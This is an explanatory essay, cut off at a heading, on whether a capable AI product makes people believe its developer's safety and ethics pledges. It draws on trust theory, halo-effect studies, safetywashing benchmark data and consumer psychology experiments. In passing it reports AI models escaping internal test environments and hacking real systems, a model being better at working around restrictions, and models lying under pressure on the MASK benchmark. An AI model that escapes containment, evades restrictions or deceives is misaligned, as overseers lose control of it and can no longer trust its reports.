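# Product capability and public trust in AI developers' safety and ethics claims

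## What it means to trust an AI developer

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train artificial intelligence models and offer products built on them. They also make public statements about how they test a model before release, how they protect it from theft, and what would make them stop building. Customers can check whether a product works, but hardly any can check these statements. A product that works very well may make the company seem believable on other matters, including how careful and ethical it is. It isn't clear that people reason this way, since surveys find low public trust in AI companies, but the inference is easy to make.

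An accountant might use an AI assistant for six months to reconcile ledgers, draft letters to clients and find duplicate invoices. She checks its work and rarely finds a mistake. Then she reads the developer's safety pledge, which promises thorough testing, tight security, a halt to development if a model becomes too dangerous, and candour about anything that goes wrong. She believes it, and if a colleague asked why, she might say that these people obviously know what they are doing.

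She has seen a fair amount of the assistant's performance, but the pledge concerns other things, most of which happen out of her sight. The company does its testing internally, before she opens the product. Security depends on who can access the model's files and what the model itself can access. The promise to halt concerns a decision the company may not face for years, about a model she may never use. Candour matters most for failures she would not otherwise hear about. She does see a few signs, such as the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but they cover a small part of the pledge.

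*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a study written mostly at Google DeepMind, describes this as an information asymmetry, because the developer knows what the technology optimises for and which safety checks its staff carried out, and the user does not. It also notes that people need less trust when they have more evidence. The accountant needs little trust for the ledgers, because she can add up the columns herself, but she has almost nothing except trust to go on for the pledge.

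### Ability, integrity and benevolence

The most widely used account of trust in organisations, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. This definition distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but his employees don't trust him with bad news. People also cooperate with parties they distrust when outside controls protect them or when they have no alternative. So the accountant's daily use of the assistant does not by itself show that she trusts the company behind it.

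On this account, a party seems trustworthy because of a combination of three perceptions. One is ability, the set of skills that lets the party get results in a particular domain. Mayer and colleagues stress that ability is specific to a domain, so a colleague may be the right person for a technical analysis but the wrong one to send to an important customer. This is a problem for the accountant's inference even before ethics is considered. Building an assistant that drafts good letters takes different skills from detecting a dangerous tendency in a model or keeping intruders out of a data centre. These skills may overlap, but she has seen evidence of only the first.

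Integrity requires that a party adhere to a set of principles and that the truster find those principles acceptable. A company devoted to profit above all else might follow that principle consistently and still lack integrity in the eyes of most customers. Evidence of integrity comes from past conduct, credible third-party reports and, most importantly, whether the party's actions match its words.

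Benevolence is the trusted party's wish to do good to the truster for reasons other than its own profit. That is a demanding standard for a company with millions of customers. Gabriel and colleagues give an example of how an AI product can show ability without benevolence. A user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, and it may make every booking without error, but the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for preference.

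Mayer and colleagues argue that ability, benevolence and integrity are separable, though they may be related. They give the example of a potential mentor. She may know the profession and the company thoroughly, which would enable her to help but not make her likely to. Even if she is also known to be honourable, a junior employee might hesitate to confess a mistake to her, because she has no particular attachment to that employee and might put the firm first. A kind mentor who lacks ability can do real damage to a career. The 1995 article is theoretical, offers propositions for others to test, and covers trust between two specific parties within an organisation. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, describes how McKnight and colleagues later adapted the model to companies that sell through websites, which customers also judge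 by competence, benevolence and integrity.

Researchers often reduce trust in AI to one number, as *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) points out. For example, the survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in the AI industry by averaging three answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The first was a general rating of trust in the companies. The other two questions asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, with "no" counted as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. Among respondents whose general rating is 4, someone who is certain that developers can control their systems but put profit first scores 4 overall. So does someone who believes they put safety first but can't control their systems, and so does someone who is unsure about both. The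 average may be an adequate measure of general confidence in the industry, but it can't show whether admiration for developers' skill has led people to trust their motives, because a rise in any of the three answers would raise the score in the same way.

### From one answer to a whole company

People can also trust different things. The accountant can trust a single output, such as one reconciled ledger, which she can verify. She can trust the product, meaning that she expects next month's ledgers to be as good as last month's. Six months of experience support that expectation, at least for the same sort of work. Trusting the company is a larger step. Gabriel and colleagues observe that a user can hardly know the motives of individuals inside a big organisation, so the proper object of trust is the institution. Finally, she can trust a particular claim, such as that the company tested this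 model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The company's general character doesn't settle whether such a claim is true, because a decent company can be mistaken and a company she would not otherwise trust can supply documents that prove its claim.

Duenser and Douglas, two researchers at Australia's national science agency, use the levels in *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) to explain why people use technology from companies they distrust. A person may dislike a company's values and still have good reason to rely on one of its products, or may have no choice because an employer requires it. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of public attitudes to AI, likewise treats trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators as kinds of trust that cannot substitute for one another.

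Duenser and Douglas also separate trust, an attitude somebody holds, from trustworthiness, a property of the thing trusted. Trust is warranted when it matches the trustworthiness, and people can trust too much or too little. The accountant infers from the good product that the company is able, from its ability that it is principled, and from its principles that this pledge is true. The first inference is fairly safe within the product's domain. Most of the difficulty lies in the second, because ability and principle are different parts of trustworthiness. The third can fail even if the second holds, since a principled company may promise more than it knows how to deliver.

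### What developers promise

How much trust a pledge requires depends on what it promises. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star", so the paper describes a standard the company hopes to reach, but an admiring reader could easily think it had already been met.

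Other claims concern security and containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research. It also covers how the company responds to incidents and discloses them, which is a claim about honesty.

Claims about restraint are promises to hold back. In its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most serious risks, OpenAI promises that if a model reaches the risk level labeled Critical, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards (quoted in Fortune, July 2026). This kind of promise tests integrity more than the others do, because the company would have the most to lose by keeping it at the moment it applied.

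Developers also make broad statements of ethical purpose. A recent one is the Paris Call, a joint declaration by governments and companies that the French presidency published in November 2026. Its signatories declare a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objected that the text lacks teeth. A statement this general is close to a claim of benevolence, and it would be hard to name an event that proved it false.

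Many of these are voluntary commitments, which are public promises about conduct that no law required the company to make. Some of them now overlap with legal requirements. Fortune described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary but added that the European Union's AI Act now obliges developers of the most advanced models to adopt a policy of that type. A law can thus require a company to have a policy and still let the company decide much of what the policy promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Only those further practices are strictly voluntary, and a customer reading a safety page will seldom know which ones they are.

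Business researchers classify promises of this sort as corporate social responsibility (CSR), which covers what a company does, or says it does, for society beyond its legal duties. CSR-washing means claiming responsible conduct that the company's actions do not match. Gabriel and colleagues use a related term, "ethics washing", for the risk that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention away from the people who build it. Claiming that a test took place when it did not is plainly CSR-washing, while stating an aspiration openly labelled as one is not. Many claims fall between these two cases, and whether they count as CSR-washing depends on facts inside the company.

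### The halo effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike introduced the term "halo" for the way a good impression of one quality spreads to others in a 1920 article, "A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings". He examined army officers' ratings of their men on separate scales, including physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Officers who rated a man's physique highly tended to rate his intelligence and character highly as well. The ratings were correlated more strongly, and more evenly, than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could be. He concluded that the officers could not judge each quality on its own and let their general feeling about a man influence every rating.

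Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *The Halo Effect* that correlations like these cannot settle the matter, because people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average, and raters who score both highly may be judging accurately. To rule this out, they filmed two interviews with the same man, a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm, respectful of his students and keen on his subject. In the other he was cold and rigid, and said he set weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one interview, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

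Students rated the warm lecturer 5.48 for likability on an eight-point scale and the cold one 3.18. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, and the cold group was overwhelmingly negative about it. The lecturer might have smiled more when playing the warm part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions. The silent films could not rule out a change in accent. The experiment also had no neutral lecturer, so it can't show how much of the gap came from warmth raising the ratings and how much from coldness lowering them (a horn effect).

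The students did not notice this. Most of those asked whether liking the man had influenced their other ratings said it had not. Students who had seen the cold version tended to report the reverse, that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. We would therefore learn little by asking the accountant whether the quality of her assistant has affected her view of its maker. A better test would give people products of different quality, tell them the same things about the company, and compare what they then believe about its conduct.

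The lecturer's case still differs from the AI developer's in two ways. The films varied his warmth, whereas the accountant is impressed by the developer's skill. The students could also see the lecturer's face and hear his voice, but the accountant cannot see the developer's tests. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a strong halo effect, which distorts people's judgement of what they can observe, from a weaker one, in which a general impression fills in what they don't know. The accountant's is the weaker kind. It probably occurs more easily, since nothing she can see contradicts her guess, and it is harder to condemn, because a favourable guess is reasonable if capable companies do tend to be careful.

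Later research on ratings addressed this point by separating true halo, the degree to which qualities really go together, from the illusory halo that raters add. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* reports an experiment in which people rated sets of videotapes. The results suggested that raters overestimate the connection between qualities only when the real connection is weak. So whether the accountant is making a mistake depends partly on how closely skill and integrity go together among companies, which data on users' beliefs can't establish.

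That leaves three questions. Do people who find an AI product capable come to believe its developer's claims about safety and ethics? Would they be justified, given what good performance can reveal about developer conduct they never see? And if they do believe the claims, how much assurance does a voluntary promise provide when people were ready to accept it before anyone had checked it?

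## When a good product is evidence of good conduct

Suppose the accountant thought, before she first used the assistant, that there was a 30% chance its developer was responsible, meaning that the company keeps its pledge. Six months later she knows the product is very good. How much she should revise her estimate depends on how often responsible companies make products this good, and how often irresponsible ones do. If both do so equally often, the product's quality is no evidence of whether the company keeps its pledge.

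### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should raise a person's confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged.

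These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the accountant starts with a 30% chance that the developer is responsible, the odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. If 60% of responsible developers and 50% of irresponsible ones make a product as good as hers, responsible developers are 1.2 times as likely to make one. Multiplying her odds by 1.2 gives about 0.51, so her belief should rise to about 34%. Counting developers gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 developers, 180 of the 300 responsible ones and 350 of the 700 irresponsible ones have a good product, so responsible developers made 180 of the 530 good products, or 34%.

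A second observer also starts out 30% confident that the company is responsible and sees the same product, but he reacts as if responsible companies were three times as likely as irresponsible ones to make a good product. He ends up at 56%. If the evidence supports a ratio of only 1.2, he should be at 34%, so his trust is inflated by 22 percentage points.

| Likelihood ratio | Odds after seeing the product | Belief that the developer is responsible |
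|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 0.51 | 34% |
| 3 | 1.29 | 56% |

By this standard, even low trust can be too high. Someone who starts at 10% and applies a ratio of 3 reaches 25%, when the correct figure is 12%, yet she would probably tell a pollster that she distrusts the company. If the right ratio is 0.8, because only 40% of responsible developers manage a product this good, even someone who starts at 30% and stays there trusts the company slightly too much.

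The accountant's later good months mostly repeat what the first one showed, which is that the product is good. They make her surer about next month's ledgers but add very little about the pledge. If she treats each of the six months as fresh evidence about the company, an easy mistake to make without noticing, she multiplies six ratios of 1.2 and gets 2.99. The 1.2 ratio itself shrinks as good products become common. If 95% of responsible developers and 90% of irresponsible ones have an excellent assistant, the ratio is about 1.06.

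### Reasons to put the ratio above 1

Safety work takes skill and money. A developer that can't train a good model probably can't build good software for catching misuse either, and one that is short of cash will struggle to delay releasing a finished model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic had delayed a release to strengthen its safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such delays costly. The company had also given outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models. A struggling company might do neither, but a good product shows only that a company has the means to be careful.

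*aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of language models' safety, security and privacy, found that models below a certain size may lack the capacity to learn complex safety behaviour. Above that size, safety depended mainly on how the developer had trained the model to behave, and models built on the same base differed sharply as a result.

Some qualities that customers pay for also improve safety. A reliable assistant, for example, causes fewer accidents. If the accountant sees hers decline to help forge an invoice, she has watched a safeguard work. Her ratio should then be above 1 for the part of the pledge about the model's behaviour, but she has learned much less about who can copy the model's files.

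A successful company also has more to lose from a disaster, which gives it more reason to be careful but also more reason to keep quiet about a near miss. Success could therefore make its promises of candour either more or less credible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful building can succeed commercially and AI companies compete on safety. If customers rewarded safety, commercial success would be evidence of it, but customers would need to know which companies are safe, and they cannot see most of the relevant conduct.

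### Reasons to put it at 1 or lower

Amodei also warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. In July 2026, people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition on slowing AI development. They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If they are right, a company that skips a test gains an advantage over one that runs it.

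Anthropic's delay shows how this could push the ratio below 1. Its customers go six weeks without a model they might otherwise have had. A rival with equally good engineers but lower standards would release its model on time, and anyone comparing the two companies' products during those weeks would prefer the rival's. Customers judge companies by what they have released, so they see the drawbacks of caution but seldom the benefits.

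Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but added that Anthropic was currently winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic could be ahead because being careful helps a company compete, or because it has been only as careful as racing allows. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that employees of leading developers feared executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Anonymous fears about future decisions are weak evidence of past conduct, but these employees can see things that customers can't.

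A more capable model also requires more care. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to the behaviour its developer intended, and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation, which compares the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, for instance by taking them up harder mountains. Anthropic's risk report on the model adds that Mythos Preview's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. So the same precautions become less adequate as a developer's models improve.

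Skilled AI developers have still failed to contain their models. Johnson reported that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments, and that some hacked into real-world systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

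These arguments suggest that the ratio varies from one promise to another, though they aren't enough to put a number on it. It is probably above 1 when the main obstacle to keeping a promise is lack of ability, as with detecting dangerous behaviour in a model or keeping intruders out. For a promise to halt development, the obstacle is how much the company would lose by keeping it. The company in the lead would lose the most, so the ratio may well be 1 or less. A ratio of 3 would mean that irresponsible companies make excellent products only a third as often as responsible ones, which is hard to believe when so many industry insiders describe pressure to hurry. Comparing developers' market position with the strength of their safety commitments would be a more direct check.

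### Safety scores that track capability

Developers also publish their models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, and a customer might expect these scores to supply the missing evidence. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything different from general capability. They used the title term to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

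They first collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models and gave each model a capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

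| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
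| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cited a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. On some others, more capable models did worse.

The difference between the two ethics results resembles the difference between ability and integrity. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises what is right. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour, the correlation with capability was −49.9%. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge may measure capability while tests of behaviour often do not, but warned against assuming this of any new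 test without checking.

Sometimes the result depended on the choice of formula. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with the language models' accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration. A developer could therefore report better calibration, in good faith, for a model that is only more accurate.

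So if the developer of the accountant's model advertises a high TruthfulQA score, she learns mainly that the model is capable, which she already knew. If she treats the score as further evidence that the developer is responsible, she counts the same fact twice. Ren and colleagues wrote that companies present capability gains as safety progress to improve their image, especially under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. They gave examples but did not measure how common this is.

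The team summarised its findings in a post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, where a reader raised a good objection. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have done more safety work on them, so the correlations could reflect the history of the field rather than anything about the tests. One of the team agreed that the correlations did not show causation and depended on which models and capability tests the researchers chose. They might not hold for later models.

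Later studies used newer models and found no dependable link. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, tested honesty by giving a model a reason to say something false about a matter of fact. It also asked the model about the same fact neutrally to establish what it believed, and counted a lie when the two answers conflicted. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested whether models would choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety.

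*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at practical tasks. The same scores correlated negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, at −0.44 across 21 models and a weaker −0.16 when the sample was widened to 40. More recent models show a similar pattern. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights in people's lives, GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable of 15 models by a clear margin, but it scored barely higher for avoiding harm than Kimi-K2.6, a much less capable model.

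### A model's score and a company's conduct

A safety score that is independent of capability describes a model rather than the company that made the pledge, but it does carry some information about the company. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them, and *aiXamine* also traced such differences to developers' training choices. A good score on such a test is therefore mild evidence that the company put effort into how its model behaves, and better evidence of this than the quality of the product.

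Even on that narrow matter, scores can mislead. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known, predefined risks. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate, which ignores how serious a failure is and how often the danger comes up. One older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. Users made the second kind of request more often, and after adjusting for that, Yu and colleagues estimated about one unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about seven for hate. Wang and colleagues found a cruder problem in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have outscored five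 of the 21 models they tested.

Most of the pledge concerns things that tests of a released model cannot measure. For example, OpenAI's listed precautions include close monitoring of models that only its staff use. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that policy researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said companies have often not deployed such internal safeguards. A company could sell a model with excellent scores while running a stronger one internally without monitoring. Anyone judging its conduct needs other evidence, such as the risk thresholds, independent audits and decision-making authority that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) considers.

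### Thin evidence and mistaken inference

People often have to judge on little evidence, which is not in itself an error. For example, Wang and colleagues tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless actions as harmless and scoring as safe on a test of harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. After seven models, it was reasonable to suspect a trade-off, but it would have been a mistake to tell developers to plan around it.

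The same goes for the accountant. If the evidence supports a ratio of 1.2, she reasons well in moving from 30% to 34%, and the observer who moved to 56% reasoned badly. This is true whether the company turns out to have faked its tests or keeps every promise it made. If the accountant can't decide between 1.2 and 0.8 and gives them equal weight, she should stay at about 30%.

She might also have a good reason for using a higher ratio. Perhaps she has read, in a source she had every reason to trust, that careless developers nearly always fail to make good products. If the source was wrong, her conclusion is wrong too, but she has weighed her evidence correctly. The second observer has no such reason. He thinks better of the company because he likes the product. Both would give the same answer on a survey, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to find out what each believes about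 how good products get made.

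## Experiments on people and companies: does skill make them seem honest?

To test whether people infer honesty from skill, researchers can describe something a person did well and ask how moral that person seems. Mattavelli, Brambilla and colleagues (2026), in *If Immoral Then Unable*, tested this inference and its reverse in four experiments with 1,418 participants. In the first, participants thought up good and bad behaviours that showed either morality or ability, then rated each behaviour on the other quality.

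Moral acts raised perceived ability about as much as competent acts raised perceived morality. However, immoral acts hurt perceived ability more than incompetent acts hurt perceived morality. Two more experiments found the same imbalance, which was larger for extreme acts than for moderate ones. In the last experiment, participants found immoral acts more threatening than incompetent ones, and this explained part of the imbalance.

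If the accountant judges her assistant's developer as these participants judged behaviour, the assistant's good work should make the company seem somewhat more ethical to her. A scandal would hurt the company's reputation for skill more than a poor product would hurt its reputation for ethics. But the participants were rating single acts and had little other information. The accountant has read the news, has opinions about technology companies in general, and may think a company and a person are different kinds of things.

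Most people say they judge morality and competence separately. In *Unethical and Inept?*, Stellar and Willer (2018) asked 98 online participants whether moral information about a doctor, an engineer and a waiter, such as the doctor having cheated on his spouse, would tell them if the man was likely to be competent at his job. For all three men, 82% of participants said such information was irrelevant. Yet in the main studies, with 1,567 participants, people judged someone less competent after learning that the person had cheated on a task, acted selfishly in an economic game or received poor morality ratings from co-workers. Nisbett and Wilson's students were similarly unaware of what had shaped their view of the Belgian lecturer.

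Stellar and Willer doubted that a halo fully explained their results. A halo should affect judgments of all of a person's good qualities about equally, with no reasoning in between. They proposed that people take immoral behaviour as a sign of low social intelligence (skill at dealing with others) and therefore expect the person to be worse at a job. When the researchers described an immoral person as highly socially intelligent, participants no longer judged that person less competent.

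Their studies look at how moral judgments affect judgments of skill, the reverse of the accountant's inference, but the same test would work on her. If a good assistant makes its developer seem better at security, that could be a halo effect or a reasonable guess, since security takes skill. If the developer also seems more generous and modest, a halo effect is more likely, because writing good software has little to do with either trait.

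### Skilled sellers who boast

Trust in a seller is closer to the accountant's situation. *Impression management attenuates the effect of ability on trust in economic exchange*, by Reimann, Hüller and colleagues, reports experiments with 5,606 online participants and 101,520 Facebook users. In Study 1A, about 600 people imagined finding a television for sale on a slightly suspicious website. The researchers varied the seller's apparent ability by changing the number of customer reviews and the star ratings. Half the participants also read a message in which the seller boasted, for example that he had never failed to deliver as promised.

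High ability raised trust from 2.00 to 3.98 on a seven-point scale when the seller didn't boast, but only from 1.61 to 2.42 when he did. Three other studies had a similar pattern.

| What participants judged | Without boasting, low to high ability | With boasting, low to high ability |
|---|---|---|
| Television seller, trust rating (Study 1A) | 2.00 to 3.98 | 1.61 to 2.42 |
| New vice president, trust rating (Study 1B) | 3.06 to 4.09 | 2.52 to 2.97 |
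| Television seller, down payment out of $300 (Study 2) | $11.77 to $29.87 | $12.07 to $20.76 |
| Television seller, trust rating (Study 4) | 2.07 to 2.79 | 1.61 to 1.66 |

Skill did increase trust, though even the skilled seller who didn't boast only reached the middle of the scale in Study 1A. According to Reimann and colleagues, a boast counts more heavily against a skilled seller than against a poor one because people hold capable sellers to higher standards, including standards of modesty.

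Study 4 tested this explanation by also asking participants about the seller's benevolence (how far he had their interests at heart) and integrity. Without boasting, high ability raised perceived benevolence by 0.61 points and perceived integrity by 0.69. With boasting, the effect on benevolence disappeared and the effect on integrity fell to about 0.18. After the researchers controlled for perceived benevolence and integrity, ability had no clear further effect on trust. The skilled seller apparently gained trust because he seemed kinder and more honest, and boasting removed most of that advantage.

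This is close to a direct demonstration of the accountant's inference, but a high star rating is evidence of honesty as well as skill, because customers give good reviews to sellers who deliver what they promised. Averaged over boastful and quiet sellers, better reviews raised perceived integrity by about 0.43 points and perceived ability by about 0.41, so participants may have read the reviews as evidence of both. Reimann and colleagues defended the method with a pretest in which two-thirds of people named stars as the first thing they looked at when judging an online seller's ability. Those people may also have used stars to judge honesty.

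Study 1B gives cleaner evidence on this point. Participants imagined working as a procurement manager under a new vice president who had either six years' experience in the industry or none. Experience is fairly good evidence of ability but poor evidence of honesty, yet it raised trust by about one point when the vice president didn't boast. However, the researchers measured only trust, so the increase may only reflect confidence that an experienced vice president would do the job well.

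The Facebook experiment was much larger, but it can't show whether skill makes a seller seem honest, because the website in its advertisements always appeared highly capable. The advertisements were for a coffee machine and differed only in whether the site boasted. About 0.056% of users clicked on the boastful advertisement and 0.091% on the modest one. There were fewer than 100 clicks in total, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. If a click counts as trust, the result supports the finding about boasting.

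People seem to know that boasting backfires. Reimann and colleagues gave 528 participants a dollar each to bet on which of four television sellers other people would trust most. On average they put 78 cents on the skilled seller who didn't boast and 17 cents on the skilled one who did.

Self-praise weakened the effect of ability on trust in these experiments, and in one of them a warning that the television might soon sell out did much the same. Some readers could likewise take a developer's account of its own carefulness as a boast. If so, a good product would do less to make the developer's pledge believable than it would for a company that said little about its own virtues. But the experiments did not test promises about future conduct, which may come across differently from a seller's claims about his record.

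### When people compare two targets

Comparing people or groups can reverse the effect of skill on how likeable they seem. In *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005) gave participants descriptions of how members of two unfamiliar groups had behaved. The descriptions made one group seem more competent but were ambiguous about both groups' warmth. Participants judged the more competent group to be colder. Psychologists call this a compensation effect because people offset a high rating on one quality with a low rating on the other.

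In-Mind's *Social Judgment* reports that people tend to see warmth and competence as going together when they judge one individual, but often see a group that is higher in one as lower in the other. The accountant, who has used one assistant for six months, may be prone to a halo effect, in which the assistant's competence makes its company seem warm too. Her colleague, who tries two assistants in one afternoon, might decide that the better one comes from the more skilled but less kind company.

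That is speculative, partly because a customer might think a company is cold and still expect it to keep its word. Stellar and Willer cautioned that findings about warmth may not apply to morality.

### Excusing a company whose product people want

Participants in the studies so far had little reason to want a favourable answer. Customers often do, because they like a product and don't want to feel bad about buying it. Moral rationalization means judging a wrong less harshly because one wants what the wrongdoer offers.

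In *Sweatshop labor is wrong unless the shoes are cute*, Paharia, Vohs and Deshpandé (2013) asked 137 adults to imagine owning a pair of Nike running shoes that retailed for $175. One group imagined that they had bought the shoes at a 75% discount and were "extremely happy" with them. The other group imagined that they had got 5% off and were satisfied. Everyone then imagined learning that Nike had used sweatshop labour, and rated their agreement with common defences of it, such as the claim that poorer countries could not develop without sweatshops.

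Agreement with the defences averaged 3.07 out of 7 among people with the large discount and 2.22 among those with the small one. The first group was also more willing to buy the shoes again, at 3.64 against 2.76, and agreement with the defences statistically accounted for about three-quarters of that difference. Both groups disagreed with the defences on average, so the larger discount only reduced their disagreement.

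The experiment varied the price of the shoes and how happy people were with them, but not how well the shoes were made. It shows that wanting a product can affect moral judgement, but wanting a product is slightly different from being impressed by its quality. Someone could strongly want an AI assistant because it saves them several hours a week, but they could also strongly want a mediocre one because it is free.

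Another of the experiments suggests that people need spare attention to construct excuses. Paharia and colleagues asked 216 students to imagine a holiday at a Caribbean resort with questionable labour practices, taken either by themselves or only by their friends. Students agreed more with defences of sweatshop labour when the holiday was their own (3.63 compared with 2.87). When they had to keep a seven-digit number in mind while answering, agreement fell to 2.78 for their own holiday and was almost unchanged, at 2.88, for their friends'.

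The team also tested how people judged Apple, the brand that participants in one experiment liked best of ten. They told 142 people that technology companies paid Chinese factories so little that some factories forced staff to work long hours in unsafe conditions. They said Apple left its factories with profit margins far below the industry average, while Hewlett-Packard left its factories with margins that were low but still above average. Some participants read about one company and some about both, and all rated how unethical the practices were.

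| How participants read the descriptions | Apple, or the same text without its name | Hewlett-Packard, or the same text without its name |
|---|---|---|
| One company, named | 4.31 | 4.20 |
| Both companies, named | 5.15 | 4.38 |
| One company, unnamed (pretest) | 5.89 | 4.64 |

*Higher scores mean more unethical, on a scale from 1 to 7.*

People who read about only one named company judged the two companies' conduct almost the same, although Apple's conduct had looked clearly worse in the pretest without its name attached. The pretest was small, with about 20 people reading the descriptions separately, but it suggests that people judged Apple more leniently when they saw its name. They stopped doing so when they read both descriptions together.

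A follow-up study first measured how much its 117 participants liked Apple. Among those who read only about Apple, people who liked it more judged its practices less harshly. Among those who read only about Hewlett-Packard, people who liked Apple more judged Hewlett-Packard more harshly. When participants compared the two companies directly, liking for Apple made no detectable difference.

People like a brand for many reasons, including its looks and what their friends own, so this doesn't test quality alone either. Still, it suggests that if the accountant's developer and a rival have both broken promises, reading about the two together may help her judge her own developer as strictly as she judges the rival.

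### Admiring the work and condemning the conduct

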